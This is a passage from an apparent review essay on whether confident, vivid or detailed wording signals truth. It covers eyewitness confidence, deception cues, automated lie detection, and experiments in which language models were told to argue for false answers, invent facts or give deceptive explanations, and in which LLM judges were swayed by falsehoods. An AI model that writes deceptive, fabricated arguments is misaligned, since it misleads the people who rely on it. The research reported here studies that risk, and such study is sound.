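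Wixted and Wells also restrict their claim to what they call pristine conditions. The lineup must contain only one suspect, who must not stand out. The officer running it must not know which person is the suspect, and must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. Someone must record the witness's confidence at the moment of the identification. Breaking even one of these rules can make confident identifications much less accurate. In one experiment, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect's photograph showed the feature, highly confident identifications were right about 66% of the time. When the researchers gave the feature to everyone in the lineup or covered it up, they were right about 86% of the time. Even that was lower than in most other experiments with fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells can't explain why.

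Later feedback can destroy the relation between confidence and accuracy. If someone tells a mistaken witness "Good, you identified the suspect", her confidence rises by about one standard deviation. A correct witness's confidence rises less, so the two become harder to tell apart. If correct witnesses start out one standard deviation more confident on average, and feedback doesn't affect them, then it will make mistaken witnesses just as confident as correct ones. Asking witnesses how sure they were at first doesn't solve the problem, because feedback changes their memory of that too.

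Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim, hesitated over police photographs for nearly five minutes before she said of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police then encouraged her, and she identified him confidently at the trial in 1985. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first saw the photographs.

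Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, agree that low confidence at the first identification is a red flag, but they doubt that high confidence is so reliable in real cases. Wixted and Wells cite Garrett's own research on people exonerated by DNA tests to claim that most of those whom witnesses had misidentified were first picked out with low confidence. Berkowitz and colleagues reply that the records can't support this. Garrett obtained records of 161 trials involving these misidentifications. Witnesses testified in only 34 of them that they had been unsure at first, and only four cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure, so nobody knows how confident most of the other witnesses were.

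Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that a first identification may already be contaminated. In their example, a shop assistant sees a stranger's mugshot in a newspaper, decides that this is the man who punched him, and then confidently picks him out of a lineup. They also cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. The same words can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust depending on who says them, and a reader seldom knows how good a stranger's judgement is.

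These objections are reasons to expect less accuracy from a confident witness, but they don't show that confidence is uninformative. In commentaries covered by the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund use the same analyses to argue that confidence can indicate accuracy even when conditions aren't pristine. Wixted and other researchers also studied 348 photo lineups that Houston police ran in 2013. According to the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, they found that identifications were more accurate when the witness was initially more confident.

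### Detail and first-hand experience

The usual reason for expecting true accounts to be more detailed comes from Reality Monitoring, a theory that the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 to explain how people distinguish memories of real events from memories of things they imagined. The theory holds that memories of real events contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Researchers on lying later applied the theory to other people's accounts, reasoning that liars often describe things they only imagined.

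A liar can also supply detail by describing a real evening and changing the date. Honest people can come to remember things that never happened. Wixted and Wells note that people who imagine a childhood event can become confident that it took place. They suggest that rehearsing a memory makes it more vivid, so it seems truer even if it is false. A witness who has told her story many times may therefore give plenty of sensory detail, some of it wrong.

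On average, though, a lack of detail is one of the better cues to lying. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a meta-analysis of 88 behavioural cues with a median standardised difference (g) of 0.10. A cue of that strength gives 52% accuracy by the formula Φ(g/2). Hartwig and Bond report a correlation of −.20 between detail and lying, which is equivalent to a difference of about 0.4, or 58% accuracy.

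Verschuere and colleagues tested whether people would spot lies better if they judged only how detailed a statement was, counting information such as place, person and time. In two of their nine studies, 338 people rated truthful and deceptive alibi statements on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who judged honesty however they liked gave true statements an average of 27 and false ones 25. Those who rated only detail gave true statements 37 and false ones 15. A third group, who rated how easily someone could check the details, separated true statements from false ones about as well as the group who rated detail.

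Verschuere and colleagues report a standardised difference of 1.11 in detail ratings, which isn't directly comparable with 0.4 because the two numbers measure different things. Each rater's scores are averaged separately for true and false statements, and 1.11 describes how consistently those averages differed in the right direction. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 87% of raters gave true statements the higher average. This doesn't mean they could classify 87% of single statements correctly. When the researchers averaged everyone's detail ratings for each statement and tested a cut-off from one study on the data from the other, they classified 65% and 67% of judgements correctly, compared with 50% and 52% for unguided ratings.

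In another study, four interviewers judged statements on the spot, treating a statement as true if they scored it at least six out of ten for detail. They were right about 91% of the 23 truthful people and 67% of the 21 liars. A low score was therefore over seven times as common among liars as among truthful people, which would make it a far stronger cue than any in the work on emphasis. However, with only 21 liars, two different decisions would have changed the 67% by almost ten percentage points.

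*A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated two of the other studies with 549 people. Participants who used detail alone were right 67% of the time when they had an explicit rule for turning it into a decision, and 62.4% of the time without one. Those who considered four cues, including detail, were right 64.2% of the time. Detail was still informative, but the advantage of ignoring other cues was small and depended on having the rule.

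This cue is unusually well suited to alibis, because an alibi reports what the speaker did and saw. If the vivid bridge letter gives the hour, the month and the size of the concrete, that is some evidence that its writer was on the towpath. It is much weaker evidence that the bridge is unsafe, which she infers from what she saw. A sincere witness to harmless vibrations could describe them in just as much detail.

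Scientific papers also report first-hand work, and their authors know things about the data that readers don't. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (2024), Michal Herzenstein and colleagues compared the wording of 299 studies with the results of later attempts to repeat them. Studies that replicated tended to be written in more confident and detailed language. Those that failed to replicate tended to be vaguer, with more positive wording and other markers of persuasion. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for many features of the studies and their authors.

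This result may be consistent with the finding that Stapel used more amplifiers in his fraudulent papers. A scientist can express confidence by stating a result without qualification or by calling it profound, and only the first is likely to come easily to someone with good data. The studies also define failure differently. A result that doesn't replicate may come from an honest researcher who was unlucky, and occasionally the original result is right and the replication is wrong.

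### When the better judge sounds less sure

Nobody has first-hand experience of the future, and in forecasting, greater confidence can go with less knowledge. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared "hedgehogs", experts who explained events through one big idea, with "foxes", who drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions. The hedgehogs made bolder forecasts and were less accurate. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, a 2020 study by Zong, Ritter and Hovy, examined people's written explanations for their forecasts and linked skill with expressions of uncertainty. Both studies predate forecasting with the help of language models, but they suggest a reason that still applies, which is that someone who knows more about a complicated question often knows more ways the obvious answer could be wrong.

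Even so, a good forecaster's confidence is informative when compared with her own confidence on other questions. Two invented forecasters each answer 100 questions. The first is calibrated. She is 90% sure of 20 answers, of which 18 are right, and 60% sure of the other 80, of which 48 are right. The second is 90% sure of everything and gets 55 right. The first forecaster's confident answers are right much more often than her hesitant ones. But if a reader sees all 200 answers without names, 73 of the 120 confident ones are right (61%), compared with 60% of the hesitant ones, so confidence is almost useless as a cue. The forecaster who hedges more is also right more often overall, with 66 correct answers to the other's 55.

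In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking tended to see very confident forecasters as less competent, unless the situation suggested that certainty was possible. Forecasters whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next also seemed more expert. These findings would favour the calibrated forecaster in the example, though the study measured perceived expertise, not accuracy.

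People can also learn whose confidence to trust without finding out who was right. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) describes an experiment in which 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard recorded advice phrased with either "I'm sure" or "I think". They noticed which advisers were well calibrated even when nobody told them the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people treat an adviser's agreement with them as a substitute for feedback, especially when they are sure of their own answer.

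If a person is right with probability a, an adviser with probability b, and they make their mistakes independently, they agree on a two-option question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on about 63% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on about 54%, so she can tell which adviser is better. But she will always agree with an adviser who makes exactly the same mistakes she does, even though he is right only 71% of the time. She will then overrate him, and she won't be able to tell from his manner that she is doing so. Readers who get their news from people who share their assumptions have much the same problem.

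The vivid bridge letter mixes testimony with a forecast, and readers should treat the two differently. Its author could have seen the lump of concrete. Her details deserve some weight if she wants a safe path, as her readers do, and if she wrote before a campaigner or another newspaper report had told her what to look for. But she could not have seen that the deck will definitely fail. An engineer who had inspected the deck might be able to justify "definitely", but would be more likely to give odds.

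## The case that style is only a confound

An editor could turn the vivid letter about the Mill Road bridge into the hesitant one in ten minutes, without learning anything about the bridge. People who think style is only a confound usually claim that it sways judges even when researchers hold the truth of the argument fixed, and that it carries almost no information about truth once researchers control for topic and source. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

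### Vividness doesn't always persuade

*Stalking the elusive "vividness" effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) reviewed the experiments on vividness and found that most had detected no effect on persuasion. The main exception was that a single case history often persuaded people more than statistics did, but case histories differ from statistics in more than vividness. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might matter mainly when several messages compete for attention.

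Blondé and Girandola reported an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations in 2016, so many of the early experiments were probably too small to detect it reliably. An experiment with 50 people in each group would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time.

Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages* (1993), Frey and Eagly found that when people weren't paying close attention, they remembered less of a vivid message and found it less convincing than a plain version. When people had to concentrate, vividness made no difference. This fits poorly with Taylor and Thompson's suggestion, since vivid messages are supposed to win the attention of casual readers. Smith and Shaffer (2000) may reconcile the findings: vivid images helped when they matched the point of the message and hindered when they didn't. Screaming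 rivets help the bridge letter because they are about the deck under load, while an equally vivid paragraph about mist on the river would probably distract from it.

### Assertive and lengthy AI answers

The evidence is more consistent for people who judge text written by language models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Assertive answers might really contain fewer errors, so the researchers compared these marks with more careful annotations by experts. The crowd workers tended to miss factual errors in assertive answers. The models are now old, but the result is about human readers, and developers still use human ratings to train models.

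In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had participants read a model's explanation of its answer to a question and estimate how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations made participants more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Length isn't purely a matter of style, because a longer explanation can also contain more reasons.

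### Language models as judges

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether confident falsehoods persuade language models too. They used questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model had to explain the correct answer neutrally. A second had to defend a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. A third read both answers in random order, chose the one it judged correct, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. They repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten length limits from 30 to 300 words.

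Even the smaller models wrote false arguments that won, and the judge was often confident in its mistake. To measure this, Agarwal and Khanna divide the judge's total confidence in its wrong choices by its total confidence in all its choices. Suppose a judge is wrong in 3 debates out of 10. If its confidence is 0.9 in each wrong choice and 0.5 in each right one, the result is 2.7/(2.7 + 3.5), or 44%. If those confidences are swapped, it is 19%. Most of the models did best, with the lowest scores, when the limit was 90 to 120 words.

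These debates don't isolate style, because the confident answer was always the false one. A judge that had no idea whether sharks get cancer would choose wrongly about half the time even if both answers were equally plain. The experiment would also need debates in which the false answer is neutral and debates in which the true answer is confident.

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, kept every claim false and varied only how the user expressed it. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a false alternative, and phrased each falsehood in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 messages. After each message they asked the model two questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. They counted the model as persuaded only if it answered yes about London and no about Paris. They left out facts the model had got wrong without any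 prompting. For each of 16 open models, they ranked the phrasings by how often each one persuaded the model, then tested whether a phrasing's average rank differed from what random shuffling would produce.

| Phrasing | Example | Persuasiveness compared with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a child | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | Higher |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | Higher |
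| Formal | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." | Higher |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | Higher |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!" | Higher |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | Higher |
| Strong certainty | "The capital of France is definitely London." | No significant difference |
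| Weak certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Lower |
| Someone's belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Lower |
| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Lower |

Hedging made a falsehood less persuasive, but "definitely" didn't reliably make it more persuasive. Several of these phrasings change the meaning as well as the style. Someone who says that the capital "might be" London has claimed less, so a model should be less persuaded. A model that answers "London" after "Suppose" may only be following the hypothetical. The comparisons of tone are cleaner, though the example of an emotional appeal is also a command. Du and colleagues report ranks, which don't show whether the effects are large or small. They also found that larger models were harder to persuade in two of the three families, and the largest model they tested had about 30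 billion parameters.

### A swayed judge may still have good evidence

Together, these experiments make it very likely that style can change a judgement when the truth stays the same. They don't show that paying attention to style is a mistake, because the researchers decided which claims received which wording, and style may still be a useful guide to truth outside the experiments. If confident people are usually right, a sensible listener will believe confident statements more readily, and a researcher who assigns confident wording at random will record that habit as a bias.

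Some cues, such as detail, both influence judges and are informative. Showing that style is only a confound therefore requires showing that it has almost no predictive value of its own.

### Why published cues may be exaggerated

In *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke argued that many published cues to deception are probably much weaker than they look. Many of the experiments were small, researchers had tested some cues only a few times, and journals prefer positive results. Luke used simulations to show that under these conditions a weak or useless cue can look strong.

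Suppose, for illustration, that liars use some kind of word slightly more often than truth-tellers, by 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams test this with 30 liars and 30 truth-tellers each. At that size, a difference must reach about 0.52 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Only about 6% of the teams will find a significant difference, and roughly one in seven of those will find it in the wrong direction. If journals publish only significant results, the published differences in the right direction will average about 0.63. Readers who convert that average to accuracy with the formula Φ(g/2) will think the cue gives 62% accuracy, when it actually gives 52%.

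Luke concluded that the existing research couldn't establish which cues were real, but he didn't show that none of them are. His argument is also weaker against studies of large text collections, such as the 17,150 texts by CEOs or the 800 pairs of retracted and unretracted papers. Researchers could still have reported the most striking of many word categories, but chance alone is unlikely to produce big differences in samples that large. With large collections, the greater danger is that the two groups of texts differ in some way besides honesty.

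### Twenty-five years of automated lie detection

Loconte and colleagues provide the most complete evidence on this problem, having gathered 289 reports on software that classifies human statements as truthful or deceptive from their words alone. The reports described 6,136 classifiers, and the researchers could pool results for 3,653 of them, tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) after adjustment to equal numbers of truthful and deceptive statements.

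That interval is narrow because it describes the average. Individual results varied widely, and nearly all the variation reflected real differences between datasets and between reports. Based on the spread that Loconte and colleagues give, we could expect a new report on a new dataset to fall anywhere from about 32% to 95%.

Single cues do much worse than trained classifiers. The figure of 55.2% for cues counted with dictionary software comes from a meta-analysis published in 2015, and the number of details that someone could check gives 59.7%. Confounds aren't needed to explain the gap between 55% and 74%, because weak cues add up. If the cues are independent, their standardised differences combine as

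g = √(g₁² + g₂² + … )

Twenty-five independent cues, each with a g of 0.26, would have a combined g of 1.3, which gives 74% accuracy. Real cues overlap (people who write "very" a lot probably use more exclamation marks too), so it would take more than 25 to reach that accuracy. But these classifiers can also use words about the subject, such as "Chicago", which counted as evidence that a hotel review was fake. The 74.4% therefore reflects all the words in a text, and style may account for only part of it.

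Loconte and colleagues compared different kinds of research to see what drove accuracy. Most of their predicted accuracies are higher than 74.4% because they average over the actual mix of studies, including datasets in which one class is much more common than the other.

| Type of evidence | Predicted accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments done offline | 62.0% | 45.4–75.6% |
| Experiments done online | 80.5% | 74.3–85.4% |
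| Every statement could be verified | 82.2% | 76.3–86.7% |
| Researchers relied on people lying when told to | 87.9% | 83.5–90.9% |
| Tested within the same dataset (cross-validation) | 81.1% | 76.4–84.7% |
| Tested on a different dataset | 76.4% | 70.7–80.7% |

Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used tasks in which researchers could verify every statement, such as describing an object or taking part in a mock crime. In 38% of reports, researchers told people to lie or be honest and trusted them to comply. In another 26%, researchers inferred who was lying, for example from court decisions or human raters' impressions.

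The baseline case in the regression behind these predictions is an offline experiment with verifiable statements and equal classes, in which a simple statistical model uses features such as word counts. This is close to the test a sceptic would ask for. The baseline log odds of 0.22 convert to an accuracy of 55%, but the interval runs from 36% to 73%, so the true figure could be no better than guessing or nearly as good as the overall average.

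The regression itself may also be unreliable. It predicts an implausibly low accuracy of 12.8% for datasets in which researchers inferred the labels from weak evidence. Reversing the verdicts of a classifier that inaccurate would make them right 87% of the time. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all of these datasets come from material found online, so the regression can't separate the effect of poor labels from the effect of the source.

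### What happens on new data

If classifiers had learned only the peculiarities of their own datasets, their accuracy on a different dataset should fall to chance. Loconte and colleagues found that it fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Applying the same change in log odds to the pooled accuracy of 74.4% would leave roughly 67%, still well above chance. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that style is only a confound.

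However, two datasets can share a confound. A classifier trained to separate crowd workers' positive hotel reviews from real guests' will probably also do well on negative reviews if crowd workers wrote the fakes in both datasets. The hotel review collections started by Ott and colleagues appear in 74 of the 289 reports. In some studies that trained classifiers on one kind of lie and tested them on another, accuracy fell to chance. One classifier that could detect false opinions failed on lies about intentions. Researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of the classifiers on any independent data.

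*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on three very different datasets. Given a few labelled examples, GPT-4o correctly classified 79.6% of statements from court trials and 74.5% of hotel reviews as truthful or deceptive, but only 55.7% of people's descriptions of acquaintances. The court statements counted as lies if the trial ended in a guilty verdict, so the model might have been picking up signs of a weak defence. In the third dataset, each speaker told both truths and lies on instruction, so differences between honest and dishonest people couldn't help the model. The confound view predicts higher accuracy on the first two datasets than on the third.

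But a much smaller model, RoBERTa, reached 67.9% on the third dataset after training on transcripts from it. With 320 recordings, the margin of error is about plus or minus five points, so the result is unlikely to be luck. RoBERTa may have learned from content rather than style, since someone inventing reasons to like a person he dislikes might use generic praise. Even so, the words carried some information about honesty when the speakers and the task were the same.

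Better technology hasn't raised accuracy much. In the pooled data, fine-tuned language models beat simple statistical models by 3.5 percentage points. Large language models, which researchers mostly used through prompts, did 1.2 points worse than the simple models. Loconte and colleagues infer that accuracy can't rise above 70–75%, partly because methods that rely on trained human coders also reach about 70%. A more flexible model should be better at finding both real signs of lying and accidental differences between datasets, so the small improvement suggests there isn't much more of either to find.

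Their review has other limits as evidence about misleading arguments. They excluded research on fake news and on deception by language models, and only 19 of the reports were mainly about false personal opinions, the topic closest to argument. They also couldn't test for the publication bias that worried Luke, because reports on classifiers seldom include the necessary statistics. They tried to reduce this bias by including preprints and recording every classifier in a report, not just the best one.

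### A stricter test

On the strict confound view, any style has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a reader who already knows the topic, the writer and the occasion. Such a reader must now also know whether a language model wrote the text. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared arguments by people and by language models on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The models' arguments were more emotionally intense, particularly in words associated with anticipation and trust. If propagandists used models more than honest writers did, emotional wording would become a sign of falsehood on that forum, but only because it indicated who or what wrote the text.

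A direct test would have the same people write honest and misleading arguments on the same topics, for the same readers and with the same motive. It would need many texts, because a small study can easily miss a weak cue. Estimating g to within 0.1 takes about 1,500 texts, even for a single cue chosen in advance.

Velutharambath and colleagues have come closest to running this test. In their first collection, of 1,031 German texts, people argued for an assigned statement and then reported whether they believed it. The researchers worried that arguing for a claim might have changed some people's minds, so they redesigned the task. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps. Participants chose the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for that statement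 and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that their texts would appear on a public forum. The new task produced 968 texts in German and 804 in English, half of them arguing against the writer's own belief.

The researchers measured the cues that earlier studies had linked to lying, including emotion, uncertainty and sensory detail. None of them correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections. In four other English datasets some cues did, but weakly and inconsistently. For example, a score for how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty in a dataset of opinions but with lying in a dataset of people's plans.

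Some likelihood ratios could have differed from 1 even though no cue was significant. The researchers tested many features, so they set a stricter significance threshold for each. If they tested about 100, a cue in the English collection would have needed a g of roughly 0.25 to be significant. A cue with a g of 0.26 in all three collections would probably have passed the threshold in at least one, but a cue half as strong would probably have passed in none. A hundred independent cues with a g of 0.1 could each miss the threshold and still give 69% accuracy together.

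The classifiers are therefore more important evidence than the separate correlations, because they can combine cues. Velutharambath and colleagues trained them on some topics and tested them on others, so they couldn't succeed by learning the topic. The classifiers performed near chance on all three collections, although some did well on other datasets. This is good evidence that when people with little at stake write short arguments to persuade, their wording hardly shows whether they believe what they argue.

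This result is weaker evidence about whether an argument misleads, because the texts were labeled by what the writers believed, not by whether their claims were true. Sorting the same texts by whether the claim is true would test the strict view directly. Arguments for true and false claims could differ in style even though no stylistic difference was detected between arguments the writers believed and those they didn't.

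## Experiments that compare false arguments with true ones

Some researchers have sorted arguments by whether the conclusion is true, rather than by what the writer believed, and measured which kind changes more minds. The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for the true answer than for a false one. If arguments for true conclusions are usually more persuasive, a reader who finds an argument convincing has some reason to think its conclusion is true.

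The results of four studies of arguments by language models appear to conflict on whether false arguments persuade people more than true ones. In two studies, invented or false arguments persuaded people more than honest ones. In another, people followed advice towards the truth far more often than advice towards falsehood. In the most recent, true arguments were more persuasive only among some listeners.

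### Permission to invent facts

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had models write short arguments from four prompts. One asked for a compelling case that would win over a sceptic, another told the model to write like an expert in rhetoric, and a third asked for logical reasoning. The fourth let the model make up facts, statistics and sources. People rated how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it.

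Arguments that models wrote when allowed to invent facts persuaded people most overall. Durmus and colleagues also found signs that reasoning and evidence, even false evidence, worked better than rhetorical and emotional language. Those models are now obsolete, but one likely explanation doesn't depend on the model. A writer who can invent facts can always supply a statistic that fits the argument perfectly, and readers may not check it.

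The study doesn't measure a truth advantage, because most of the claims were opinions with no agreed right answer, and an invented statistic can support a sensible policy.

### False explanations of headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, used statements that were definitely true or false. Each of 589 people rated 20 trivia statements or news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), which gave 11,780 observations. After each rating, an AI system gave them feedback and they could revise their rating. Some people saw only a label calling the statement true or false, while others saw an explanation. Everyone received both honest feedback and deceptive feedback, which called true statements false or false ones true.

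Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They also raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than a wrong label did.

The comparison with labels isolates the effect of the explanation fairly well, because a wrong label and a deceptive explanation both push the reader toward the same wrong answer. It shows that the explanation has an added effect, but it can't separate the effects of reasons, technical detail and length. Danry and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. A model could defend the headline by naming lyophilisation and chromatography, which vaccine makers do use, and then claiming that these processes worsen the crisis. Most readers would need some time to find out which part was false.

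The comparison with honest explanations is harder to interpret, because people's ratings often start closer to the truth, which leaves honest explanations less room to move them. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 5, people initially give true statements an average rating of 4 and false ones a 2. An honest explanation can then move the average by at most one point, and a deceptive one by at most three. If both kinds close half the distance, honest explanations will move ratings by 0.5 and deceptive ones by 1.5, even though they are equally convincing. A model may also write differently when it defends a falsehood, so a bigger effect could come from the wording as well as the false content.

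Logically invalid explanations were less credible, which weakened the deception. Danry and colleagues call an explanation valid if it directly supports the claim, even if its premises are false. "The deck moves 40 millimetres under a lorry, and any deck that moves more than 30 will fail" supports closing the bridge to lorries, even if someone made up both numbers. "Lorries use the bridge every day, and the council ignores complaints about potholes" only seems to support closing it. A reader can notice the difference without knowing anything about bridges, however vivid or plain the wording is. But checking validity exposes only badly constructed deceptions, and honest people make invalid arguments too. Neither a tendency to think reflectively nor low trust in AI reliably protected participants from deceptive explanations.

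### Right and wrong quiz answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had both people and models argue for right and wrong answers. In the first study, 1,242 Americans were quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia, some paired the right answer with a made-up one (the Incan civilisation or the "Shiamesh"), and some asked for short-term forecasts. A fifth of quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with another participant or with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the persuader was randomly told to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

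A follow-up study used the model DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

| Persuader | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer | Accuracy gained from truthful persuasion | Accuracy lost to deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 12.2 points | 15.1 points |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
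| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 8.3 points | 17.5 points |

DeepSeek's first two figures cover only the trivia and made-up-answer questions. On those questions, people followed human persuaders 89.8% and 28.2% of the time. The last two columns compare quiz takers who had a persuader with those who worked alone.

The changes in accuracy show no advantage for truth. Human persuaders lowered accuracy with false arguments as much as they raised it with true ones, and both models lowered it more than they raised it. These changes are a better guide than how often people followed the persuader. People followed Claude to the right answer 88.6% of the time and to the wrong answer 45.7% of the time. But people who took the first quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so most of those who followed Claude to the right answer would have reached it anyway.

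These figures don't rule out a truth advantage among people who knew the answers. If quiz takers either knew an answer or guessed, and nobody was misinformed, accuracy of 70.2% would mean that they knew about 40 answers in every 100 and guessed the other 60, getting half of those right. A truthful persuader could then correct 30 wrong guesses, and Claude corrected about 12. A deceptive persuader could talk people out of 30 right guesses and also the 40 answers they knew. If Claude changed right guesses as easily as wrong ones, guesses would account for 12 of the 15 points by which it lowered accuracy, and known answers for the other 3. For human persuaders, guesses alone would account for the whole loss.

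Under these assumptions, true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones to people who were guessing, but people who knew the answer were hard to fool. The DeepSeek results fit this pattern less well, since the same calculation implies that its arguments led people to abandon about 18% of the answers they knew. Liu and colleagues note that participants' high accuracy without help left truthful persuasion less room to improve it.

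The wording analysis compared models with humans, not true arguments with false ones. Humans used hedges about 40% more often than the models, while the models used more absolute words, such as "completely" and "totally". Quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used absolute words, but hedges made no detectable difference. Claude used only about one more absolute word per quiz than humans did. This gap statistically accounted for roughly 1.5 points of Claude's lead of about 8 points over humans, though persuaders who favor such words may also differ in other ways.

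The count covered only eight absolute words and left out "definitely", which both models used freely in the published sample chats. Claude correctly told one quiz taker that Edvard Munch's famous painting was "definitely The Scream". DeepSeek wrongly told another to "definitely go with false" when asked whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. These chats show that the models could sound certain whether they were right or wrong, but two chats are too few to show how often they did.

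### When truth and falsehood have equal room

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, chose questions that people got right only about half the time. Participants answered 30 of them, on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. (It falls.)

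Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The advisor had to argue for an assigned answer, and the models had permission to lie. Over the first four conversations, the advisor built a record of being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. Except in Experiment 3, about half the participants had started with the right answer to the fifth question, so there were about as many minds for false arguments to change as for true ones.

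| Conversations | Listeners' average initial confidence | Success for true answers | Success for false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, last conversation (Experiment 1) | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| Both models, first conversation (all experiments) | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-5, last conversation (Experiment 4) | about 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Humans, last conversation (Experiment 4) | about 90% | 65% | 33% |

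When listeners were unsure, the model succeeded slightly more often with false answers, but the difference could easily be chance. The human persuaders in Experiment 4 clearly succeeded more often with true answers than with false ones. GPT-5's odds of success were about 2.4 times as high for true answers as for false ones, but the confidence interval runs from slightly below 1 to nearly 6. That result falls just short of statistical significance (p = .060), so GPT-5 may still have had an advantage with true answers. The human and model advantages didn't differ significantly (p = .271), so the experiment doesn't establish that truth helps humans more.

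The listener's confidence mattered more clearly. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the listener and the model's track record couldn't explain the result. True answers succeeded 81% of the time and false ones 71%. The estimated advantage of true answers was about 1 percentage point for listeners who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

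Most of that increase came from listeners who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated success of false arguments fell from 82% to 60%. Among those who had started with the wrong answer, the estimated success of true arguments fell only from 83% to 77%. This fits the quiz results, which suggested that people who knew the answer were hard to fool. The analysis was exploratory. Leaving out the 12 conversations in which the model gave up its position reduced the overall advantage of true arguments to just below statistical significance, although the link with confidence grew stronger.

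By these estimates, a listener can infer little from being persuaded. For someone who was 50% confident, true and false arguments work almost equally well, so being persuaded is almost no evidence either way. For someone who was 90% confident, the likelihood ratio of false to true is 60/77, or about 0.78. Participants who were at least 90% confident were wrong 45% of the time, so an advisor who always disagreed with them would be arguing for a falsehood 55% of the time. Being persuaded should lower a listener's estimate of that probability from 55% to about 49%.

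### Do people just argue badly for what they don't believe?

Human persuaders answered every question themselves before they learned which answer to defend, and they sometimes had to argue against their own answer. Their success in the last conversation varied with whether they were arguing for or against it.

| Answer argued for | Persuader's own first answer | Opposite of persuader's first answer |
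|---|---|---|
| True | 56% | 74% |
| False | 43% | 26% |

False answers were more persuasive when the persuader had initially given the same answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard, mentally or socially, to argue convincingly for what they think is false.

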